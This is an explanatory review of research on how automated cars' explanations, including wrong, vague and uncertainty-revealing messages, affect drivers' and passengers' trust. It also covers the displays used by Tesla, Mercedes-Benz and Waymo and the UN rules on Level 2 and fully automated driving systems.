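Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road in front of a Level 2 car. The car can brake or fail to brake, and its message can be helpful or misleading in either case:

| Car's action | Message | Best response from the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Right: it brakes | Right: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing." | Let the car brake |
| Right: it brakes | Wrong: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing." | Let the car brake, but perhaps trust its detector less |
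| Wrong: it keeps going | Reveals the error: "Road clear, keeping speed." | Brake |
| Wrong: it keeps going | Hides the error: "Slowing down for a pedestrian." | Brake |

When a pedestrian is in the road, the message "Road clear, keeping speed" describes the road wrongly, but it may accurately report what the car has detected. A driver who can see the pedestrian learns from it that the car will not stop. The message "Slowing down for a pedestrian" describes the road correctly, but it is far more dangerous if the car is not slowing down, because it gives the driver a reason to wait. Researchers therefore need to record separately whether a message is true of the road and whether it is true of the car.

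To find out whether explanations make trust more appropriate, an experiment would have to:

- include all four combinations, and the same scenes without any explanation
- record trust or reliance in every scene, before the failure becomes obvious from the car's movement
- vary how often wrong explanations coincide with wrong actions
- include enough failures to measure how people respond to them.

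For each kind of explanation, researchers could then calculate discrimination, which is how much more often people rely on the car when it handles a situation than when it fails.

Meeting the last requirement takes many participants. Suppose each person experiences one failure, as in Kunze's heartbeat experiment, and an explanation lowers the share of people who keep relying on the failing car from 70% to 50%. An experiment would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With more failures per person, the experiment would need fewer people, but they would learn to expect failures, which real drivers seldom experience.

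### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested the first two combinations in an online experiment with 232 people in the US. Their average age was about 24, and almost three quarters were women. Participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds in which the car dealt with problems such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or a flat tyre at high speed.

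Each person saw nine drives in three versions, with the explanation written on the dashboard and spoken by a synthetic voice. When a pedestrian made the car brake, for example, the three explanations were:

- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

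The car drove identically in all three versions. After each video, people rated the car and the explanation and chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
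| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The fall in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because the driving had not changed. But losing confidence is not unreasonable, because a passenger who hears "Merging right" while the car brakes in its lane learns that some part of the system is making errors, and cannot tell whether that part also steers the car.

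The study's design may partly explain the size of the effect. Participants who saw the same drive three times could easily notice that only the explanation had changed, and may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to react to it. There was also no version without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. The researchers nevertheless suggest that designers who are not confident in their explanations should perhaps not use them.

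The researchers also measured general trust in automated vehicles before and after the videos. It did not change significantly, except that people felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterwards. The wrong explanations seem to have affected judgments of particular drives much more than opinions about automated cars in general.

Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to make sure the car describes its action correctly before they work on the reason. This makes sense for safety, since a driver who wrongly believes that the car is braking may fail to brake. But their main results do not show that errors about the action matter more. A wrong reason alone lowered every rating, and adding a wrong action lowered each one further, but by a smaller amount. Confidence, for example, fell by 1.48 points with the wrong reason and by another 0.84 when the action was also wrong. The researchers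 did not test a wrong action with a correct reason because they thought the combination implausible, so the separate effect of a wrong action is unknown.

The consequences of the stated action mattered somewhat. When the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out, satisfaction fell by a further 0.46 points and confidence by a further 0.45. Comfort also fell further, but not quite significantly (p = 0.07). There was no significant effect on whether people would rely on the car, but few chose to rely on it after any error of this kind, so reliance had little room to fall.

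This potential harm is different from the drive's own risk of harm, which people rated, along with its difficulty, after the version with the correct explanation. For each additional point of risk on the 0–10 scale, comfort was 0.43 points lower, confidence was 0.22 points lower, and the share of people willing to rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower. For each additional point of difficulty, that share was about 6 percentage points higher, possibly because people doubted that they could handle the difficult situations better themselves.

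A wrong reason reduced comfort less in more harmful situations, possibly because comfort was already low there, and reduced it more in more difficult ones. Neither harm nor difficulty significantly changed how much comfort people lost when both the action and the reason were wrong. These results are less certain than the main ones because the analysis covered only 24 different drives, and the more harmful drives were usually also the more difficult ones (a correlation of 0.69), which makes the two effects hard to separate.

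### Vague explanations that hide errors

A car can avoid many wrong explanations by giving less detail. "Vehicle ahead" is still correct if the car has mistaken a van for a bus. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether passengers feel safer when explanations hide such mistakes.

In one study, 39 people aged 18 to 59 took three rides of about four or five minutes in a virtual-reality driving simulator. They were passengers in a Level 4 car and could not take control. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs". On the other two, the explanations were detailed enough to expose every mistake, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying a green traffic light was switched off. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these detailed rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on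 the other. The researchers had edited the mistakes into the explanations, and the car drove correctly throughout.

| | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

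After the ride with 12 wrong explanations, 25 of the 39 participants commented that the explanations were implausible, compared with three after the ride with one wrong explanation. Participants were also significantly more anxious on the ride with 12 than on either of the other rides. Omeiza and colleagues report that perceived safety dropped between the two detailed rides, but they give no p-value for this.

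The study's results do not support the further claim in its summary that vague explanations led people to feel less safe. Perceived safety was practically the same with vague explanations as with nearly faultless detailed ones. It averaged a point higher in the vague ride than in the ride with many exposed mistakes, but neither difference was significant.

The vague ride also isn't a proper test of hiding errors, because the researchers did not specify how many mistakes its explanations concealed. A fair comparison would describe the same 12 mistakes vaguely to one group and precisely to another. Each version also had its own route, so route differences may have influenced the ratings.

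One participant still felt that the car understood more when its explanations were less specific, which illustrates the risk of vague wording. With general terms such as "vehicle" instead of "van", this person wrote, "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings".

Hiding harmless mistakes from a Level 4 passenger may be defensible. Knowing that the car has confused a van with a bus can worry passengers, but there is nothing they can do about it. The mistakes did not affect the driving in this experiment, so the extra anxiety served no purpose. In real traffic, however, a car that misidentified the subjects of half its explanations might well drive badly when such a mistake mattered, and a passenger could reasonably decide not to use it again.

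A Level 2 driver needs the information more urgently. If the car misclassifies a red light as switched off, the driver can tell from "traffic light off", but not from "traffic sign ahead", that the car may not stop. Omeiza and colleagues similarly suggest that remote operators could use the errors exposed by explanations to decide when to take control.

### Failures that drivers can feel

People can also learn about a car's limits by watching it drive, and an explanation helps them calibrate their trust only if it adds to what they learn this way. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, recorded how trust changes after failures that were not explained. The 40 participants, aged 19 to 52, each made three motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. They could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but were still responsible for safety. Eight times per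 drive, they rated their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

The first drive was in sunshine with reliable automation. During the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly within its lane four times, and participants believed half of their payment depended on how well the drive went.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
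| Share of viewing time on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance therefore changed together in a sensible direction. The experiment cannot show whether the rain, the swerves or the money mattered most. The high-risk drive always came second, but the researchers argue that practice would have raised trust, so the order probably did not cause the result.

On the third drive, the automation failed twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the beginning for half the participants and near the end for the others. Trust dropped by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, which is not a significant difference. In the group with early failures, trust was already rising significantly ten seconds after the second one ended, and it eventually recovered completely. Drivers watched the road more during the minute around the first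 failure and then returned to their videos. (The paper's conclusion states that monitoring decreased after failures, but the results show an increase.)

Ebinger and colleagues see the quick changes in trust as a sign that drivers calibrate it well. The drop was appropriate, but the recovery is harder to judge. The car had twice left its lane without warning, and nobody had told the drivers why or whether it would happen again. A few minutes of good driving are weak evidence that such a fault has gone.

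The researchers want to help drivers rebuild trust faster after a temporary failure, so that they do not lose the benefits of automation. An explanation could do this, and the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people lose less trust when they know why a failure happened. But how much trust an explanation restores should depend on the cause it gives. "Lane markings were covered by a spill" would justify trusting the car again a kilometre later, whereas "Camera fault" would not. If explanations restored trust equally in both cases, drivers' trust would become less appropriate.

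The simulator results also suggest that explanations could help most with failures drivers cannot immediately feel. Drivers responded to swerves without help, but they cannot tell that the car has overlooked a pedestrian until it fails to brake. In Kunze's experiment, drivers without an uncertainty display did not adjust their trust as the fog thickened.

### Explanations as a general sign of competence

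Critics of explanations doubt that people examine them closely enough to tell right from wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, set out the argument for AI systems that give advice:

1. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can.
2. They therefore do not check every explanation, but form a general idea of how competent the AI is.
3. An AI that can explain itself seems more competent, whatever the explanation says.
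4. People then follow its advice more often, including when the advice is wrong.

If this is right, explanations make people more willing to rely on the car whether or not it can handle the situation, as Explanation A did in the invented example.

In an experiment reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), people made decisions online with an AI's advice. Their decisions were no better when they saw explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses the data, reports that explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was correct and worsened them when it was incorrect, a difference the average concealed. The reanalysis also found that people lost much of the achievable performance by accepting the AI's recommendations in the wrong cases. An overall score could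 not have shown this poor discrimination.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested ways to keep people from following wrong AI advice in an online study with 199 participants. A simulated AI advised them on replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. The others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These obstacles significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but some still did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped the most. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy mental effort.

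This supports the first two steps, since people did better when something made them think. It is less direct evidence that explanations make an AI seem competent regardless of their content. The remedy also doesn't suit a driver who has only seconds to respond to a takeover request. It might work in training, where a simulator could prompt learners to predict what the car will do before seeing its explanation.

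More recently, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, listed a "trust-explanation gap" among the symptoms of deeper faults in the field. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems and conclude that most such systems do not help people make sense of the AI well enough to build trust. Their position paper reports no new experiment and concerns explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. An outline around each pedestrian in the planner's input differs because it shows information that the car actually uses. The psychological argument could still apply, since an impressive display may raise trust even if the viewer never checks it.

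### Explanations that reveal limits

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that explanations have often increased people's reliance on AI predictions, whether correct or incorrect. They argue that this effect depends on whether people use the explanation to verify the prediction. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarizes that work and concludes that explanations help more when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general.

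Studies of language models provide some evidence for this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources, which people can check, to a model's answers reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Explanation B produced the same pattern in the invented example. People also took inconsistencies within an explanation, which they can see without looking anything up, as a sign that the answer might be unreliable.

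Telling people about an AI's limits in advance seems to be less effective. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who evaluated an AI that detects skin cancer. Everyone judged 15 cases, each with the AI's prediction, a reliability score and a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the prediction. Five groups received different introductions beforehand. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a great deal. Another saw no examples.

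The researchers measured calibration as the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance. Learning about the limits made no reliable difference to overall trust in the system. It had some effect on trust in individual predictions, but only compared with the group that saw no examples, and only for three of the six performance measures. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions had practically the same effect.

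The cases participants saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction explained 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how well the AI was performing.

But part of this result follows from the way they measured calibration. Someone who rated their trust at 70% for every case would be 10 points off with a set in which the AI was right 80% of the time and 20 points off with a set in which it was right 50% of the time, without noticing any difference between them. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, so most of the 31% may have arisen this way.

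There was also no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but this is inconclusive because the statistical models testing it did not give reliable estimates. A more useful analysis would compare each person's trust in correct and incorrect predictions, which should be possible because the data are public.

The study weakens the case for a general warning before the first ride, but it provides less evidence about warnings during a drive. Knowing that small changes to an image can mislead an AI is not enough to identify which prediction is wrong, just as knowing that a car struggles in fog is not enough to identify which pedestrian it has missed.

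### Driving experiments on either side

Two driving studies fit the idea that explanations make a car seem competent regardless of what they show. In the Munich survey, people expected to trust a car more after only hearing about a windshield display. Viewers of the street video from Ulm rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher when they could see its network making mistakes.

The experiments with wrong explanations are the best evidence that content matters. Kaufman's three versions received different ratings, which would not have happened if people responded only to the presence of an explanation. Wrong explanations may be easier to spot in driving because anyone who is watching can see whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with specialised tasks such as medical diagnosis, where spotting a mistake takes expertise, and they cite a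 study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations. Even in a car, an explanation is harder to check when the passenger is reading or a bus hides the pedestrian.

Even so, Kaufman's participants also lost confidence in the driving when the explanations were wrong, so people may treat an explanation's accuracy as a sign of general competence. If so, the critics' argument would need to be changed but not abandoned, since people do read the explanation but may still draw too broad a conclusion from it.

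Kunze's heartbeat display most clearly supports the claim that revealing limits can improve trust, because drivers trusted the car more when it was more reliable. But the car failed only in the thickest fog, so the experiment could not compare how much drivers relied on the car when it coped and when it failed at the same level of displayed uncertainty.

Kaufman's data show how often people would rely on a car that can handle the situation, which is half of the discrimination measure. This rate fell from 36.5% with a correct explanation to 16.0% when the explanation gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason. The car handled every situation in the analysis, so the wrong explanations made people less willing to rely on a car that was driving correctly.

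The other half, how often people would rely on the car when it fails, is missing. It is possible to estimate what it would take for the reaction to be useful, on the assumption that people respond only to the explanation and cannot yet see the failure. Then

discrimination = (*r* − *w*) × (*f* − *c*),

where *r* and *w* are the shares of people who rely on the car after a right and a wrong explanation, *f* is the proportion of explanations that are wrong when the car fails, and *c* is the proportion that are wrong when it copes. Kaufman's results give *r* − *w* = 0.365 − 0.160 = 0.205. The values of *f* and *c* below are invented:

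| Wrong explanations when the car fails | Wrong explanations when it copes | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.092 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | −0.010 |

In the first row, losing trust after a wrong explanation helps people a little, because wrong explanations are ten times as common when the car fails as when it does not. In the second, it only makes people rely less on the car overall. In the third, the explanations always sound right when the car is failing, so people rely on it slightly more in situations it cannot handle. The first row is more likely if the explanation and the driving depend on the same detections, and the second if a separate model writes plausible sentences about the scene. Tests of faithfulness are therefore also relevant to whether people should lose trust in a car that gives wrong explanations.

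Kaufman's team could also study trust when the car makes mistakes, with fairly little extra work. They had filmed three other drives in which the car made mistakes, such as breaking the speed limit or failing to yield properly, but excluded them from the analysis for that reason. Ratings of those drives would be a start, although viewers may not have noticed the mistakes, and the explanations were not written to reveal them. New videos could show the car failing to brake for a pedestrian and end just before the collision, with the explanation "Road clear, keeping speed" in one version and "Slowing down for a pedestrian" in another. Viewers could only say whether they would take control, so a simulator study would still be needed to test whether they would do it in time.

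## What cars on the road display and what regulations require

Cars on the road give people simpler information than most of the experimental displays described so far. Tesla shows drivers the traffic the car has detected, Mercedes-Benz uses coloured lights and takeover messages, and Waymo has given robotaxi passengers short reasons for stops. None of the three companies describes showing how sure the car is about a particular road user. UN rules for Level 2 systems are meant to give drivers enough information to supervise the car, but this need not include reasons for the car's actions.

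### Tesla: a picture for the supervising driver

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, describes a system that steers, changes lanes and handles junctions on any type of road. The driver must watch the road throughout, as at Level 2.

A display behind the steering wheel shows the road and the objects the car has detected, such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs. It highlights the objects that the system is "actively controlling for". Blue arrows appear in the lane when the traffic ahead slows down, and on highways a message announces actions such as lane changes. Tesla's online guide *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* adds that a blue line represents the car's path.

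The highlighting comes closest to showing why the car acts. If the car slows down near a cyclist and a parked van, and only the cyclist is highlighted, the driver can infer that the car is slowing for the cyclist. But the manual does not explain how the software chooses what to highlight, so the highlighted object may not always be the one that caused the manoeuvre.

Tesla also warns that the display may omit some of the objects, road markings and signals that the system takes into account. This weakens the argument that drivers can learn from visible mistakes, because the system may have detected a pedestrian whom the display doesn't show. The safe response is to assume that it hasn't and prepare to brake. But if the car then usually stops by itself, drivers may learn to ignore such omissions.

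Another warning is never to predict where the car will stop or continue through a junction, because its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". This is sensible advice, but a driver who follows it has to treat every junction as a possible failure, which defeats much of the purpose of explanations. The planned path could help, but only if it shows early enough whether a stop is planned.

When the system cannot steer, a chime sounds and the display shows "Take over immediately" without explaining why. Leaving out the reason is defensible because the driver may have only a few seconds to react.

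Tesla monitors drivers as well as informing them to keep them attentive. A cabin camera checks whether they are watching the road. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the drive, and after five such incidents the driver loses access to it for a week. This limits drivers' reliance on the system, however much they trust it. But drivers in the Leeds experiment acted late under automation even though they had usually seen the hazard, and a camera that checks only where drivers are looking would not have detected that delay.

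### Mercedes-Benz: lights, distances and takeover messages

Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024) describes a Level 3 system for approved divided highways in the US at speeds of up to 40 mph. The person in the driver's seat may watch videos on the central screen but has to take over when the car requests it. Lights on the steering wheel show the state of the system:

| Light | Meaning |
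|---|---|
| Pulsing turquoise | The driver has requested automated driving |
| Steady turquoise | The car is driving |
| Yellow | The approved stretch of road ends soon |
| Pulsing red | Take over, or activation has failed |

The driver's display also shows the distance to the next event that will limit the system, such as a tunnel. As the car gets closer, the lights turn yellow, then red if the driver does not respond. This resembles the early notice that participants in Wiehr's simulator study preferred.

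The car may also request an immediate takeover, without early notice, when it detects roadworks, a pedestrian near the lane, an emergency vehicle or unsuitable weather. The supplement describes no gradual indicator like Kunze's heartbeat. The yellow light means a known limit is close, not that the car's detections have become less certain.

A takeover then proceeds in steps:

1. The lights pulse red, an intermittent tone sounds and the display shows "Take full control of vehicle!"
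2. If the driver does not respond, the tone speeds up and the seat belt tightens.
3. After at most ten seconds without a response, the car brakes briefly as a warning, switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill.
4. Once it has stopped, it unlocks the doors and, if possible, calls an emergency centre.

At 40 mph, a car travels about 180 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds may be enough time for a driver to regain control of the car, but not to learn much about the surrounding traffic, judging by the typical takeover sequence that Wiehr and colleagues describe.

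Mercedes-Benz gives reasons mainly when the system is unavailable. If the driver tries to switch it on when it is not ready, a message indicates why. Some of these messages include a remedy the driver can apply immediately, such as adjusting the air conditioning because the windshield has fogged up.

The message "Temporarily Unavailable Sensors Dirty", which applies to several driving systems, is less reliable. It can appear when the sensors are dirty or damaged, but also in heavy rain or snow, or after a long drive without other traffic, for instance in a desert. The sensors are unavailable in all these cases, so the driver correctly learns that some functions may not work, but the stated cause can be wrong. A driver in the desert might stop to clean sensors that are already clean. A simple fixed message can therefore be unfaithful too, if designers use the same wording for several causes.

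The car also keeps records that could help explain a crash. It stores the times of takeover requests and changes of control, and a separate recorder saves sensor data in certain crashes and near crashes.

### Waymo: reassurance for passengers

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, so passengers do not have to supervise them. Waymo (2019) describes a screen that always showed a simplified view of what the sensors detected, with a message about the current situation. If the car stopped for longer than usual, the message might be "yielding to pedestrians", and the passenger could find those pedestrians on the screen. The display showed what the car was doing, why it was doing it and what it had detected.

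In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from around the same time, Waymo's design lead Ryan Powell adds that the screen showed the car's path in green. The car used sound sparingly, for example to explain why it had braked suddenly for something the passenger could not see. Neither account explains how the software chose which reasons to give passengers, so it is unclear how accurately they reflected the car's actual decision process.

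Waymo drew pedestrians and cyclists from the lidar's laser points because riders liked to see the figures' arms and legs move. It tried drawing other vehicles the same way, but they looked half finished because the laser reflects only off the sides that face the car. Powell's team worried that this would make riders doubt how well the car understood its surroundings, so it drew the vehicles as plain blue shapes instead.

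This was probably an improvement, because a half-drawn vehicle did not mean the car had failed to detect it. But a designer who wants to avoid raising doubts might also hide real errors, for example by smoothing out the flicker on a pedestrian whom the car detects only intermittently. Riders would then trust the car more than if they saw how it was performing.

The newer interface gives passengers more control over how much they see. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces the Ojai, a vehicle whose three screens show different information depending on where people sit. A "Calm Mode" dims the passenger's screen and leaves very little trip information. That may suit experienced riders, since participants in Hamid's study who already trusted automated vehicles tended to prefer fewer messages. The announcement does not mention the sensor view or reasons for stops, so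 it is unclear how much of the 2019 design remains.

### A voice assistant that cannot explain the driving

The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's language model. Passengers can ask it to change the temperature or tell them about the journey, the neighbourhood or Waymo. Waymo says the assistant runs separately from the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data. It can pass on a request to pull over but does not otherwise control the car's movement or route.

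This separation limits the harm the assistant's mistakes could do. But a passenger startled by sudden braking may well ask the assistant why it happened. The assistant cannot look up what the car detected, so any specific answer would be a guess. An assistant without driving data should therefore tell passengers that it doesn't know.

Passengers can also ask a human support agent for an explanation. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, agents receive live information about the trip and typically answer calls within 60 seconds. That is too slow for a passenger who wants to know why the car has just braked hard, but fast enough during a long wait behind a lorry.

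The filing also describes a visual and audible warning if a passenger opens the door when a cyclist or another road user is approaching. Although a Level 4 passenger cannot affect the driving, their awareness can matter for safety because they can still injure a cyclist with the door.

The Tesla and Mercedes-Benz manuals do not describe a language model that explains its driving decisions. Models that reason in words, such as Alpamayo, differ from assistants that only talk to passengers.

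### What the displays leave out

The displays differ most in the reasons they give:

| | Detections | Plans | Reasons | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Level 2 | Road users and kerbs, possibly incomplete | Path and lane changes | Highlighted objects | Alert when a camera is blocked |
| Mercedes-Benz, Level 3 | Vehicle ahead and road edges | Distance to the next known limit | Why the system is unavailable | No confidence level |
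| Waymo, Level 4, 2019 design | Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | Path | Short status messages | None described |

Waymo's passengers received the clearest explanations of the car's behavior, even though they cannot intervene. This is reasonable because a passenger has time to read a message such as "yielding to pedestrians" and has no other way to find out what the car is doing, while a Level 2 driver should be watching the road.

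Not showing uncertainty to the driver is harder to justify at Level 3, where Kunze's heartbeat display of uncertainty helped drivers take over more safely in a simulator. However, before adding such a display, a manufacturer would have to show that its own uncertainty indicator predicts failures on real roads.

### The makers' evidence on trust

Waymo presents its displays as a way to build trust but gives little evidence that they do. In the Google Design interview, Powell reports that people tend to trust the technology fairly quickly and that cautious driving "sometimes gets misinterpreted". He gives no figures, and people could also come to trust the car because it drives well. The Tesla and Mercedes-Benz manuals are instructions for using the systems and contain no measurements of trust or awareness.

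The experiments in the earlier sections mostly tested prototypes, often with people who had never used an automated car. Owners have months to learn which messages matter, and robotaxi riders have chosen to use the service, so the results may not apply to either group.

Waymo could run a useful experiment fairly easily. At the beginning of 2026, it provided more than 450,000 rides a week, according to its Waymo filing. Suppose it hid the reasons for stops on a random 1% of one week's rides, showed them on another 1%, and surveyed the passengers. If one in ten responded, there would be about 450 answers in each group. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point trust scale, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

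2.8 × 1.5 × √(2/450) = 0.28 points.

This would show whether the reasons increase trust, but not whether they make it more appropriate.

The same experiment would be riskier with Level 2 drivers, who may need the information it removes. A safer version would add information to the existing display and measure how early drivers brake or steer when the car makes a mistake.

### Status, takeover requests and reasons

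Rules can require a car to show that the automation is on, to request a takeover, or to give a reason for its behaviour. A coloured light is enough to show that the automation is on, and the car can request a takeover with a tone and a short message. To give a reason, the car has to identify what caused its action.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems (DCAS). It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum for international vehicle rules. The regulation warns that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work correctly and to supervise it less. It therefore states that these systems "shall provide sufficient information to enable the driver to supervise the assistance provided."

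This sentence states a purpose in the regulation's introduction. Authorities decide whether to approve a vehicle by checking it against paragraphs 5 to 10. The stated purpose still calls for more than a light that shows whether the system is on. A supervising driver also needs to know what the car is about to do, though not necessarily why.

According to the introduction, Level 2 systems are also expected to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road or both. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

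It also calls for a common standard for messages and signals, so that drivers can use different cars safely. Tesla currently displays "Self-Driving" in blue when the driver has to watch the road, while Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise when the driver may watch a video. Someone who regularly switches between the two could confuse the meanings of the two colours.

### The new regulation on automated driving

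In June 2026, the UNECE forum approved rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, at least under some conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN regulation is number 185 and covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. It is broader than UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

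Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 in the countries that accept it. The United States does not belong to that agreement, but it has taken part in work on a parallel set of rules. According to a notice in the US Federal Register, the draft of those rules covers safe interactions between the user and the driving system, among other subjects.

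The debate about Regulation 185 has partly been about what a person needs to know before taking over. In May 2026, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed an explanation of one of its paragraphs. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car would continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting, dashboard symbols or changes in dashboard colour.

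These examples show the system's state but give no reasons. They could still be useful if they prompt people to look up early, as the heartbeat display in Kunze's study did. But someone who looks up only when the light turns red still has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC asked for a change to the rules on early notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they argue that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the car begins. Under their proposal, telling the user to prepare would not count as the start. If a warning like the yellow light in the Mercedes did start the formal handover, manufacturers might have a reason to delay it, even though drivers benefit from more time.

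None of these provisions and proposals mentions a duty to give reasons, which would be harder to enforce. An approval authority can check on a test track whether a takeover request appears in time. To check a reason, it would also have to find out what caused the manoeuvre, for example by repeating the test without the cyclist given as the reason. If the rule required only that the car give some reason, a message like "Sensors Dirty" in the desert could satisfy it. An accurate display of the next manoeuvre would be easier to check, because the authority could compare it with what the car does a few seconds later.
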